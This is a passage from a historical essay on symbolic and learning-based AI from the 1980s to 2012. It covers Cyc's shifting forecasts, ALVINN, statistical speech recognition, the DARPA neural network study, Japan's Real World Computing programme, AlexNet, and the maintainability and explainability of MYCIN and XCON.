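For AI the evidence is less direct. Arnold writes that the Fifth Generation project directly stimulated the IKBS programme. However, Britain's science research council had already planned a special AI programme in 1981, though it also expected to cut its spending on the subject. British researchers were therefore already interested in knowledge-based systems, but they probably wouldn't have got the money without the Japanese project.

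Despite their earlier interest, British enthusiasts were not an independent check on Japan's choice, because ICOT itself had built on Prolog work done at Edinburgh. The two groups had read the same papers and used the same tools, so they were likely to make the same mistakes. Counting each programme as a separate test of symbolic AI would therefore overstate the evidence for any probability estimated from the record.

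The ways governments departed from Japan's plan may be more informative. DARPA, the Alvey Committee and the Soviet specialists all knew about the plan, but none of them based a whole programme on logic programming. Some of their reasons were practical. British companies wanted help with chips, and Soviet researchers lacked decent computers. Still, copying Japan's reliance on logic programming would have been the easy response, and they all chose to spread their money more widely.

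## Cyc and the attempt to write common sense by hand, 1984 to 2026

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was an American consortium in Austin, Texas, that pooled its members' money for long-term research. Bobby Inman, a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency, headed it. In 1984 MCC took on an AI project led by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist from Stanford. Lenat wanted to write down everyday common sense so that other programs could use it.

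Cyc became a separate company, Cycorp, in 1995, and it outlived every national programme of the 1980s. Japan and DARPA each ended theirs after about ten years, but Lenat worked on the same idea for almost four decades, so his supporters can't easily argue that somebody stopped him too soon.

### Why common sense came first

Lenat had already built two programs that made discoveries on their own for a while and then stalled. AM, from 1976, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It arrived at the idea of prime numbers, then ran out of interesting things to try. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb, and with Lenat's help it designed a fleet that won a war-game tournament in 1981. Lenat concluded that both programs stalled because they contained too little knowledge about the world.

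Expert systems seemed to have the same problem. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a 2006 paper by the Cyc team, gives the example of a program with many rules about skin diseases. The program is useless outside that subject, partly because its rules don't include the fact, obvious to any human doctor, that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

### The forecast and how it moved

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) set out a ten-year plan in *CYC*. A small group would first encode about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, one of each type, together with the common sense a reader needs to understand them. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained people would add the other 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying a similar entry and editing it. Someone entering Britannia metal, for instance, could start from the entry for pewter. At one paragraph a day, the whole encyclopedia would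 take about 150 person-years.

The plan set an unusually clear test for failure. If the first 400 articles were not within reach after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". Lenat and colleagues also predicted that each new article would need fewer new common-sense concepts as the collection grew. In late 1985 each one needed dozens, and they guessed that this would fall to about one for every ten articles. Nobody can check that guess, because by 1990 the team had turned from the articles themselves to the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out.

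Machine reading played only a small part in the 1985 plan. People were to enter the whole encyclopedia, and if they fell behind, a reading program might help with the remaining articles. Reading became central a little later. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that a program learns at the edge of what it already knows. They held that people have to enter nearly everything until the program reaches a threshold where it knows enough to understand ordinary text, and that it can then acquire the rest by reading and later by doing experiments. Lenat compared the manual work to priming a pump.

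They estimated that such a system would need about a million concepts, and several rough calculations gave similar answers. For example, 30,000 encyclopedia articles with 30 concepts each make 900,000. But each calculation included a guessed number, and assuming 10 concepts per article would have given only 300,000. Most of them were also estimates of how much an educated person knows, which may be very different from how much a machine needs to know before it can learn by reading.

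In *CYC*, a report at the halfway point, Lenat and Guha (1990) still argued that the project might finish within five years. The predicted dates then slipped repeatedly. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a history based on papers, talks and press reports, collects many of the later forecasts.

| Forecast made | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A whole desk encyclopedia encoded in about ten years | The team changed its approach by 1990 |
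| 1991 | About 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, after which reading would be the easier way to add more | About 1 million by 1995, nearly all entered by hand |
| 1995 | High hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In 2006 an automatic system got about half its sentences right |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from the public | About 15 million by 2015 |

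By 1995 Cyc had taken about 100 person-years of work. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success". He described a million hand-written axioms as the critical mass that would let Cyc begin reading and learning in the mid-1990s. By his count Cyc had reached that number, but he now expected the benefits over the following decade.

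### Contexts and special reasoners

Cyc's knowledge base consists of *assertions*, statements in a formal language called CycL. The first version stored knowledge in *frames*, which are forms with a blank for each property of a thing. Frames could record that coke is grey, but they were awkward for expressing one party's belief about another's wish, as in "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize". The team therefore moved to a richer form of logic.

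Many common-sense statements are only usually true. For example, people can't see each other's hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc therefore places every assertion in one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. "You cannot see anything" belongs in the context of total darkness, and a story about vampires can have a context where vampires exist. Two contexts can safely contradict each other because Cyc must check their assumptions before carrying a statement from one to the other. Within a context, most assertions hold by default, and Cyc compares the arguments for and against a conclusion.

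CycL's expressiveness made reasoning slow. No program can find every valid conclusion in a language this expressive, and a general theorem prover can spend a very long time looking for even a simple one. Cyc's programmers therefore kept adding special reasoners, each fast on one kind of problem. One might handle only categories that exclude each other, so that it could tell at once that a scalpel is not a surgeon. The reasoners share partial results through a common workspace. Liu reports that Cyc had 2 reasoners in 1986, about 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The most general one was so slow that the team switched it off in 2010.

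ICOT had hoped to get speed from parallel hardware while keeping one simple inference method. Cyc got its speed from a large collection of shortcuts, which people had to write and maintain in addition to writing the facts.

### One inference, step by step

Lenat and colleagues showed how general knowledge could improve a medical expert system. Suppose a doctor enters the rule that if a patient answers yes to "Do you have x?", the system should conclude that the patient has x. The rule fails when a patient lies or mishears the question. In an ordinary expert system, someone would have to notice each kind of failure and add an exception, whereas Cyc was meant to find the exceptions itself from its general knowledge.

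1. The doctor tells Cyc that asking a question in an interview is a kind of querying. Cyc has no other facts about interviews.
2. Cyc looks for a list of ways in which an interview question can fail. There is no such list, so it looks up how to make one: break the action into parts, find what each part requires, and suppose that each requirement is not met.
3. Querying is a kind of two-way communication, so it includes a message from the doctor to the patient and a reply. It also includes two acts of remembering, one by each person.
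4. A message requires that the receiver understands it and that the sender wants to send it. Remembering requires that the memory is accurate.
5. Two messages with two requirements each give four possible failures, and the two memories give two more.

The six exceptions include a patient who misunderstood the question, did not want to tell the truth, or remembered wrongly. Cyc can also infer that one exception, a doctor trying to mislead the patient, is unlikely because patients receive a service from doctors.

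The exceptions came from general facts about communication and memory, not from anything entered about lying patients. Those facts would apply equally well to a job interview. Being able to reuse them is an advantage over rules like MYCIN's, and it shows why Lenat thought a large knowledge base would make each new rule more useful.

Passing general facts down to particular cases in this way also produced mistakes. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue was still a statue after someone had melted it. The builders had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but had not thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape. They could easily correct this error once they saw it, but could not know how many similar gaps remained.

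### What the money bought

Liu estimates from scattered public statements that Cyc reached about 30 million assertions after some 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million in spending. The labour was about thirteen times what the 1985 plan allowed for encoding the encyclopedia, although it also included work on software and for customers.

Lenat pointed out that the number of assertions is a poor measure of what Cyc could do. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations. One general rule, that two occupations are unrelated unless one is a type of the other, replaced about a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". A knowledge base can therefore improve while getting smaller. Lenat's point is fair, but it also makes a forecast of "10 million facts" hard to interpret, and the same is true of the Fifth Generation targets for numbers of rules.

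Cycorp supported itself through contracts, and about half its revenue between 1996 and 2005 came from American government agencies. Its Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008, held more than 200,000 assertions about terrorists, groups and attacks. A lightly trained intelligence specialist could enter up to 100 assertions an hour by typing simple English and correcting the system's interpretation.

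The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives a sample request, "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation). An earlier version showed doctors possible interpretations of such a phrase, and they picked the pieces that matched what they meant. Stanford Magazine's obituary of Lenat, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, also lists Goldman Sachs, which wanted help detecting insider trading.

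Cyc was useful to these customers, but it is less clear that they needed its common sense. Lenat said in 2019 that the Cleveland work had required about 120,000 new assertions, and that 95% of the assertions used to answer its queries were already in Cyc. If so, the answers depended heavily on Cyc's general knowledge. But anonymous former employees have written online that programmers often hand-coded answers that Lenat believed Cyc had derived from general principles. Nobody has independently verified Lenat's figure or the former employees' accounts.

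Independent tests could have settled the matter, but there were very few. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic methods, complained in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Some organisations had tested it but kept the results private. According to Liu, Cyc never competed on public benchmarks, the shared tests that let researchers compare systems.

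### Did reading take over?

Machine reading never replaced hand entry. In 2016 Lenat told MIT Technology Review that Cyc was essentially done and that most of what remained was specialist knowledge. But in 2023 he said people still checked each new axiom by hand before it entered the knowledge base.

The project's productivity also rose too little to suggest that reading had taken over from hand-coding. Lenat's figures for 1995 work out at about 10,000 assertions per person-year, and the figures for the whole project at about 15,000. Liu does find that the cost per assertion fell later, from about $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. This could be a modest sign that reading had begun to help, but Liu suspects that Cycorp was by then mostly adding business rules that its customers had already written down, which are easier to encode than everyday knowledge.

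Turning English into CycL was the main difficulty. The team had met the problem in its first year, when it tried to encode the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. It found six possible meanings. For example, the wings might be small compared with a metre stick, the wings of other water birds, or the rest of the grebe's body. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are small for its body by the standards of water birds. A person could work this out and choose the right form in CycL, but a reading program would have to do the same for almost every sentence.

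Lenat thought that only a system with common sense could resolve some ambiguities in language. In 1995 he gave the example of police who arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". Readers know that "they" means the police in the first case and the demonstrators in the second, and Lenat wrote that statistics could not settle such questions. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that by 2019 neural networks trained on large amounts of text were getting more than 90% of a set of similar sentences right. This showed that a program could pass Lenat's test without a hand-built knowledge base, though the researchers did not think it proved that the networks had common sense.

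Lenat took some account of this in his last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), which listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, such as explaining its reasoning and weighing arguments for and against a conclusion. He and Marcus argued that large language models, which write fluently but make things up, lacked many of these abilities, and that Cyc had most of them. They proposed a hybrid system in which Cyc could check a language model's answers and supply true statements to train it on, while the language model could translate English into CycL and suggest new assertions.

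The proposal may be a good one, but it reverses the original forecast. Lenat had expected hand-written knowledge to make machine reading possible. By 2023 he wanted systems trained on raw text to do the reading for Cyc.

Lenat died in August 2023. By then his company, Cycorp, had become profitable by selling specialised systems to businesses, and all its funding had come from commercial work since 2016. At a meeting of expert-system pioneers in 2018, a Cycorp speaker called the company "the last surviving large expert system company", although Lenat had started Cyc to get beyond expert systems. Liu found no sign, as of 2025, that Cyc was progressing towards general AI.

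### Was Cyc too small or too closed?

Defenders of hand-written knowledge can reply that Cyc never got big enough. In 2001 Lenat estimated a typical person's knowledge at about 100 million assertions, more than three times the number Cyc ended up with. The project also cost only about half as much over four decades as Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project in eleven years.

This reply can't be ruled out, because nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether there is one. But Lenat had named smaller numbers in advance, a million axioms and then 10 million facts, and Cyc passed both without the predicted change. By 2015 he thought the pump was 95% primed. The 1985 paper had already suggested that if Cyc failed to improve other programs, it might not have reached the steep part of the curve yet, an explanation that a supporter could give however large Cyc became.

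Neural networks were also once too small, and later worked much better at scale, so a long disappointing record doesn't prove that an approach will never work. But faster computers let researchers train larger networks on more data without hiring people to write each fact, whereas Cyc's main cost was skilled labour, which does not get cheaper in the same way. The machine reading that was supposed to remove this cost never arrived.

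The complaint that Cyc was too closed is stronger. Cycorp kept most of its work secret. It released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc from 2001 to 2017 and gave researchers a larger version, but outsiders found Cyc hard to use. Even a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right context for a new assertion. Other groups therefore had little chance to find and fix its weaknesses, or to show that a different design would have done better. Cyc tested one team's way of writing down common sense, and another team might have got further with the same money.

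Secrecy may also have hidden some successes. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later joined Google, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, such as ways of representing context, have affected most people's lives. Guha is not a neutral judge, since he helped to build Cyc, but the project's ideas plausibly spread further than the product did. Cycorp is much less likely to have had a system that could teach itself by reading and kept quiet about it, because Lenat had promised such a system for decades and revealing it would have helped him win over his critics.

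## Why learning methods overtook symbolic ones, 1986 to 2012

Lenat expected people to write down most of what Cyc needed to know before it could learn for itself. Meanwhile, other researchers gave programs examples and let them learn from the start. Some of their money came from programmes that also backed expert systems. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme helped to pay for two of the clearest cases, a neural network that steered a van and speech recognisers trained on recordings.

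### ALVINN

While Martin Marietta was testing the Autonomous Land Vehicle near Denver, Carnegie Mellon University had its own test vehicle, the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a neural network that steered the van.

The network had 1,217 input units. A video camera supplied a coarse picture of 30 by 32 points, and a laser range finder supplied another of 8 by 32. The remaining unit recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous picture. The inputs fed 29 units in a middle layer, which fed 46 output units. Of these, 45 stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van took the direction whose unit was most active. The network had about 36,600 connections (1,217 × 29 + 29 × 46), each with a weight to learn.

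Pomerleau's team trained the network by back-propagation on 1,200 pictures of artificial roads, because photographing enough real ones would have been slow and moving the camera would have meant starting again. The team wrote a program to draw the pictures, with nearly 200 settings for features such as width, curvature and shadows. The target output was a "hill" of values, with 1.00 at the correct direction and 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 at successive units on either side, so that a slightly wrong turn counted as a smaller error than a badly wrong one.

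After 40 passes through the pictures, the ALVINN network's steering direction was within two units of the correct one on about 90% of new artificial roads. It then drove the real van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather. A conventional vision program had recently driven the same course as accurately and twice as fast, but it ran on Warp, a parallel computer, while ALVINN ran on an ordinary workstation.

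ALVINN therefore drove no better than the conventional program, but it was much quicker to build. Once the road-drawing program existed, training took half an hour, whereas other groups at the university had spent many months writing and tuning programs that performed similarly. Training also adapted the network's method to the pictures, while the engineers in Denver had to make such changes by hand. When the roads were all one width, the network's middle units responded to whole roads in particular positions, but when the widths varied, a typical unit responded to a single edge.

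People still supplied a lot of knowledge. Pomerleau used only the blue part of the camera picture because it separated road from surroundings best, and the road-drawing program contained many decisions about what roads look like. Learning from a human driver was also a problem because someone who drives well rarely shows the network how to recover from a mistake. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reports training techniques that let the network learn to drive from a person's driving in under five minutes. According to *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC* in VisionBib, a computer vision bibliography, the network eventually drove on real highways in light traffic at 55 mph.

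This was still only road-following, a small part of what DARPA wanted from its scout vehicle. Long drives across open country came much later. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles over more than 130 miles of desert trails, and none lasted 30 minutes. Five finished the following year. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning Stanford team, attributes the win to the team's emphasis on machine learning in a note printed with Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*. Thrun may not be the best judge of why his team won, but ALVINN's history makes his explanation plausible.

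### Speech recognition and shared tests

In speech recognition, learning overtook written rules well before neural networks became good at the task. The new recognisers used statistics. Given a recorded sound A, they looked for the sequence of words W that made this product largest:

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. A *hidden Markov model* estimates it by treating each word as a chain of basic sounds and using recordings to learn how long each sound is likely to last and what its signal is likely to look like. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA's researchers used 48 basic sounds, plus silence. The second factor is the probability that someone would say those words at all. The simplest way to estimate it is to count how often each word follows another in a large collection of text.

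Roland and Shiman give the example of "right" and "write", which sound the same. The first factor is therefore equal for both spellings. If "turn" is followed in the text by "right" 150 times and by "write" once, the program rates "turn right" as 150 times more likely than "turn write", without anyone having to write a rule about giving directions.

DARPA also gave competing laboratories a common test. Price, Fisher and colleagues (1988) describe a collection of more than 21,000 recorded sentences, read by 160 people, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words for asking about naval ships. They set some speakers and sentences aside for testing. The usual score is the word error rate:

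word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program replaced with a different word, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. If someone says "turn right at the light" and the program prints "turn write at light", it has made two errors in five words, a rate of 40%.

The accuracy of Sphinx, Carnegie Mellon's speech recognition system, depended heavily on the test conditions. *An Overview of the SPHINX Speech Recognition System* (Lee, Hon and Reddy, 1990) reports an error rate of 29% when any of 997 words could follow any other. A grammar that cut the effective choice at each point to about 60 words reduced the error to 6%, and one that cut it to about 20 words reduced it to 4%. The famous result of about 95% accuracy on 1,000 words therefore depended on knowing roughly what people would say. Sources also disagree about the system's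 speed. The Good Science Project says the 1987 system worked in real time, but Roland and Shiman say it ran at "10 times real time", which normally means ten seconds of computing for each second of speech.

Even so, the shared test let outsiders see that the method was improving, and it affected funding. Jack Schwartz cut DARPA's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, but he raised the speech budget, protected the Navlab, and started small programmes in neural modelling and machine learning. The budget for expert systems research fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990.

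Statistical recognisers later had trouble with ordinary conversation. Seide, Li and Yu (2011) of Microsoft tested a good one on recorded telephone calls and found a word error rate of 27.4%. When they used a deep neural network to estimate the probabilities of the sounds, the rate fell to 18.5%. They kept the hidden Markov model around the network, so the change was less abrupt than a change of paradigm.

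### The forecast of 1988

By 1987 neural networks were fashionable again, and about 2,000 people attended a conference on them in San Diego. DARPA's Tactical Technology Office asked for short papers on possible research and received almost 300. It then commissioned a five-month study, reported in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who had worked on neural networks since about 1960, directed the study, and many of the panel members also came from the field.

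They heard some 250 presentations, including one by Marvin Minsky, a leading critic of early neural networks. They also heard from the physicist Richard Feynman, who asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques did the same job. Researchers described 77 applications, but only four were in use. One judged loan applications, another watched a production line for light bulbs, a third recognised 100 spoken words, and the fourth steadied the signal on long-distance telephone lines. The telephone application was the greatest commercial success and contained a single artificial neuron.

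The panels' main forecast was that neural networks would find a "niche" alongside databases and expert systems and were highly unlikely to replace either. But Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official who sponsored the study, expected neural networks to provide "the next major advance in computing technology". The panels thought networks might eventually handle vision, speech and robotics without special software for each task, but gave no date.

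They were much more specific about hardware. Existing equipment could process roughly 10 million connections a second, compared with a billion for a fly's nervous system. They expected new technology to process a trillion a second and store 10 billion connections within five or six years. They expected most of this improvement to come from special devices, such as analogue chips, gallium arsenide circuits and optical processors.

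The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reported that the study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years. *Military Funding*, a web page on the history of the field, puts the figure at $390 million. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that DARPA was expected to start with a much smaller two-year programme of "seed grants".

The study is a useful comparison with JIPDEC's 1981 report. Its participants had good reason to promise a lot because they stood to receive the money, but they underestimated how far their method would eventually go and were too optimistic about when the hardware would arrive. Insiders' forecasts can therefore be wrong in either direction, and it would be a mistake to discount them all.

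### Japan's second attempt

When the Fifth Generation project ended, MITI started another ten-year programme, Real World Computing. Its planners thought computers had become good at logic and calculation but were still bad at handling incomplete or mistaken information. In JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1992), a MITI official suggested that the new techniques would help with diagnosing cancer early, building telephones that translate automatically and measuring the world's carbon dioxide balance. In the same issue, Nobuyuki Otsu, of the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory, described the aim as "human-like flexible information processing", with learning as one of its most important topics.

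Neural networks were one of the programme's four research areas, along with theory, massively parallel computers and optical technology. Kahaner (1992) adds that MITI expected future systems to combine these with logic programming. The programme was thus closer than its predecessor to the methods that later succeeded, though neural networks were only part of it.

Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the new plan would be almost identical to the old one if "neural networks" replaced "logic". This is unfair in one respect, because the planners had learned from ICOT. They wanted rival approaches to compete in the early years and intended to narrow the field only after an evaluation halfway through. They also left most technical targets open, which made the programme harder to score.

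Before it began, its proponents hoped for $30–40 million a year, or $300–400 million in all. The planned annual budget was close to the Fifth Generation project's annual cost.

From 1992 to 1996 researchers explored all four areas. In 1997 the managers regrouped the work under two headings, "real world intelligence" and parallel and distributed computing, so neural systems no longer had their own division. AIST Today's *リアルワールド・コンピューティング（RWC）プロジェクトの集大成を展示* (2001), an official account of the final exhibition that October, describes an office robot that gave directions and helped to arrange meetings. It also describes an artificial hand that responded to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles, and chips, already used in mobile phones, that rearranged their own circuits.

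The work came from 54 laboratories. Computerworld's *Japan RWC project offers glimpses into IT future* reports that 19% of the research was ready to sell, and that officials expected this to rise to 89% within five years. One product already on the market was SCore, software that made a group of ordinary personal computers work together like a supercomputer. This success with parallel computing on commodity hardware is striking after ICOT's experience with special machines.

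The programme produced useful components but nothing close to general AI. MITI had not promised general AI by 2001, so it did not miss a target here, as JIPDEC did with Go and translation. The programme included serious work on neural networks, had about the same money and time as the 1980s one, and ended eleven years before neural networks had their breakthrough in vision. Its similar result weakens the simple explanation that Japan failed in the 1980s because it chose symbols over learning.

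### AlexNet

That breakthrough came in the annual ImageNet challenge. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as particular breeds of dog, after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and an error meant that all five were wrong. The 2011 winner had an error rate of about 26%.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network now called AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. They had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports that the 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had trained on additional images. A single network had an error rate of about 18%, still far lower than any other team's.

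AlexNet had 650,000 units and 60 million weights. Its first five layers were *convolutional*, meaning that they applied the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, so the network could recognise an edge or a patch of fur wherever it appeared. Three ordinary layers then combined the results. Krizhevsky trained it by back-propagation, the method Pomerleau had used, for about 90 passes through the images. This took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

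The scale had changed more than the basic method. AlexNet was trained on 1,000 times as many pictures as ALVINN and had about 1,600 times as many weights. At their peak, its two graphics cards could together do about 1.6 trillion multiplications and additions a second. The 1988 panels had expected roughly this speed by about 1994, but it arrived some eighteen years late, in a mass-market product.

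Expectations changed quickly because the margin was so large and because Krizhevsky and colleagues had found that bigger networks and longer training kept improving the results. They predicted further gains from faster GPUs and larger data sets. By 2015 the winning entry's error rate was below 4%, and the leading entries were all deep networks.

The runner-up to AlexNet in 2012 was also a learning system, not an expert system. It started from features of the picture that people had designed, such as the directions of edges, whereas AlexNet learned its own. By then hardly anyone was trying to recognise photographs with written rules. AlexNet's win showed that networks could learn better features than specialists could design, but it did not test whether they could reason.

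### Why the symbolic programmes fell short

There are at least four explanations for the disappointments of the 1980s, and each predicts something different about what would have helped.

**Knowledge acquisition did not scale.** If this explanation is right, symbolic systems should have done well where the knowledge they needed was limited or already in symbols, and badly elsewhere. Most cases fit. R1 and DART, which worked from lists and tables, did much better than the land vehicle and Cyc. Learning systems need human labour too, since people had to label all the ImageNet photographs. But saying whether a photograph shows a dog takes a few seconds and little training, while writing facts for Cyc took skilled staff. The explanation fits ICOT less well, because its programmers spent most of their time on parallel software and never built a knowledge base large enough to test it.

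**Special hardware lost to commodity hardware.** This explains why nobody bought ICOT's inference machines. It doesn't explain why ICOT's programs fell short of intelligence, because they became no cleverer when its language later ran well on ordinary computers. Special hardware was also sometimes useful. Pomerleau trained ALVINN on the Warp machine, which Strategic Computing had funded. Graphics cards are specialised chips too, but gamers paid for their development, so researchers could buy them cheaply.

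The view that committees fixed a method too early fits Japan best and the other cases badly. Treleaven replied that ICOT's planners had no alternative when they chose logic, with neural networks "a good seven years away". That is reasonable for neural networks, but too strong as a general claim, because researchers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon were already using statistics to recognise speech in the 1970s. Speech was one of JIPDEC's own targets, so the early commitment to logic may have held back that work. DARPA and Britain, however, spread their money over many methods, and no committee stopped Lenat from changing his. Real World Computing left its choice of method open for five years and still did not find the approach that later succeeded.

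**Any method would have failed with the computers of the 1980s.** For neural networks this is close to a matter of arithmetic. AlexNet needs about 720 million multiplications to process one picture, and roughly three times as many when it is also learning from it. The whole training run therefore took:

720 million × 3 × 1.2 million pictures × 90 passes ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁷

Even researchers who believed in neural networks could not have trained AlexNet in 1988. At the 10 million connections a second that MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave for existing equipment, training would have taken more than 700 years. The fastest experimental machine in the study would have needed about 60. Nobody had a million labelled photographs to train it on, either.

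Increased computing power explains the progress of neural networks better than that of symbolic AI. ICOT and Cyc also got much faster computers, but neither improved nearly as much as neural networks did with extra computing.

The first and last explanations together best account for the record. Cheap computing eventually removed one of the main obstacles for neural networks, but the difficulty of acquiring knowledge still held symbolic systems back. This judgement rests on a handful of cases and leaves open whether a symbolic system that acquired its own knowledge would have improved in the same way.

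### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning who had sat on one of the study's panels in 1988, made a more general argument in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and somebody overtakes them with a simpler method that uses much more of it. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that can keep making use of more computing power.

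The history of speech recognition and AlexNet's victory over hand-designed features both support this well. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed convolutional layers because they knew that an object looks much the same wherever it is in a picture. They also had to collect and label enormous data sets. Brooks added that computing might not keep getting cheaper at the old rate, and that this approach used a lot of energy. ALVINN supports his point about human ingenuity, since its builders decided a lot about roads before training began. Still, these were a few general choices, made once, and people did not have to add to them for every new fact the system learned.

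The Fifth Generation project raises a harder problem for forecasting with Sutton's lesson. JIPDEC's committee also bet on computing power and a general method, since Prolog works by search, one of the two kinds of method Sutton favours. His advice to prefer methods that improve with more computing is sound only if people can tell in advance which methods those are.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Hooker's main example of an idea that succeeded late was neural networks. They need the same simple arithmetic done on many numbers at once, which the ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s did slowly and graphics cards do very fast. Hooker pointed out that one well-known network needed 16,000 processor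 cores in 2012, and that a year later another team matched it with a handful of graphics chips.

If Hooker is right, the failure of symbolic AI is weaker evidence against the approach than it seems. Logical search jumps unpredictably between branches, which graphics cards handle poorly, so symbolic methods may have been at a disadvantage since about 2012.

This argument is hard to apply to the 1980s because symbolic AI then had some of the most favourable hardware any AI method had received. Governments and companies built machines specifically for Prolog and for Lisp, the other main language of symbolic AI, while neural network researchers mostly used ordinary workstations. Hardware is also only partly a matter of luck. Krizhevsky wrote his own software to train networks efficiently on graphics cards, and chip makers designed new products for neural networks once the results justified it.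 A method that shows clear gains from more computing can attract better hardware, as neural networks did after 2012. ICOT got its specialised hardware before its methods had shown such gains, and they did not show them afterwards.

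## Whether symbolic systems were transparent in use

By 2012 learning methods had overtaken hand-written rules in speech and vision. A supporter of symbolic AI can accept this and still argue that people would understand a symbolic system better than a learned one. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s provide some evidence on this, because a few ran for years and their maintainers wrote about the experience.

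Understanding a system can mean reading a single rule and knowing what it does, tracing one answer through the steps that led to it, or predicting how the whole system will behave, including in untried cases. A reader can do all three with the program about Tom's aunt because it has only three lines. In larger systems, people could often read the rules but not predict the behaviour. Prediction matters most for safety, because a trace of a harmful action usually comes too late to prevent it.

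### The reasons missing from MYCIN

MYCIN's builders put a lot of work into explanation. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that experts would accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions. When MYCIN asked for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. After a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it. These explanations showed the rules MYCIN actually used.

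William Clancey joined the project in January 1975 and found that he could read a rule without understanding it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay that April on why one simple rule was so hard to understand. The rule removed the antibiotic tetracycline from consideration if the patient was under seven. He worked out the reasons missing from the rule in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981), a report that became a well-known journal article in 1983.

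1. Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth.
2. It discolours the teeth.
3. People don't want discoloured teeth.
4. So doctors should avoid giving the drug to young children.

MYCIN contained only the age limit and the conclusion, not the reasons for the rule. A doctor who knows the reasons can tell when to break the rule, for example when a child has a life-threatening infection that no other available drug will treat. Neither MYCIN nor a person who had only the rule could work that out.

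Other rules mixed medical knowledge with instructions for running the program. One rule about meningitis applied to alcoholic patients over 17. The builders put the age condition first so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, but in the written rule it looked like a medical finding about adults.

Wallis and Shortliffe noticed similar gaps in MYCIN, which Shortliffe had created. One rule recommended the antibiotic carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic, but left out that the two drugs strengthen each other against certain serious infections. A novice would need to be told this, so MYCIN's explanations worked best for specialists, who already knew it.

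Adding the reasons would have helped, but perhaps less than the team first hoped. In the 1970s they saw the reasons as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 Clancey saw them as accounts written after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

### Keeping XCON up to date

R1, the program that configured Digital's computers, had 772 rules in June 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the production version, XCON, had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 3,100 rules a year, or about twelve every working day.

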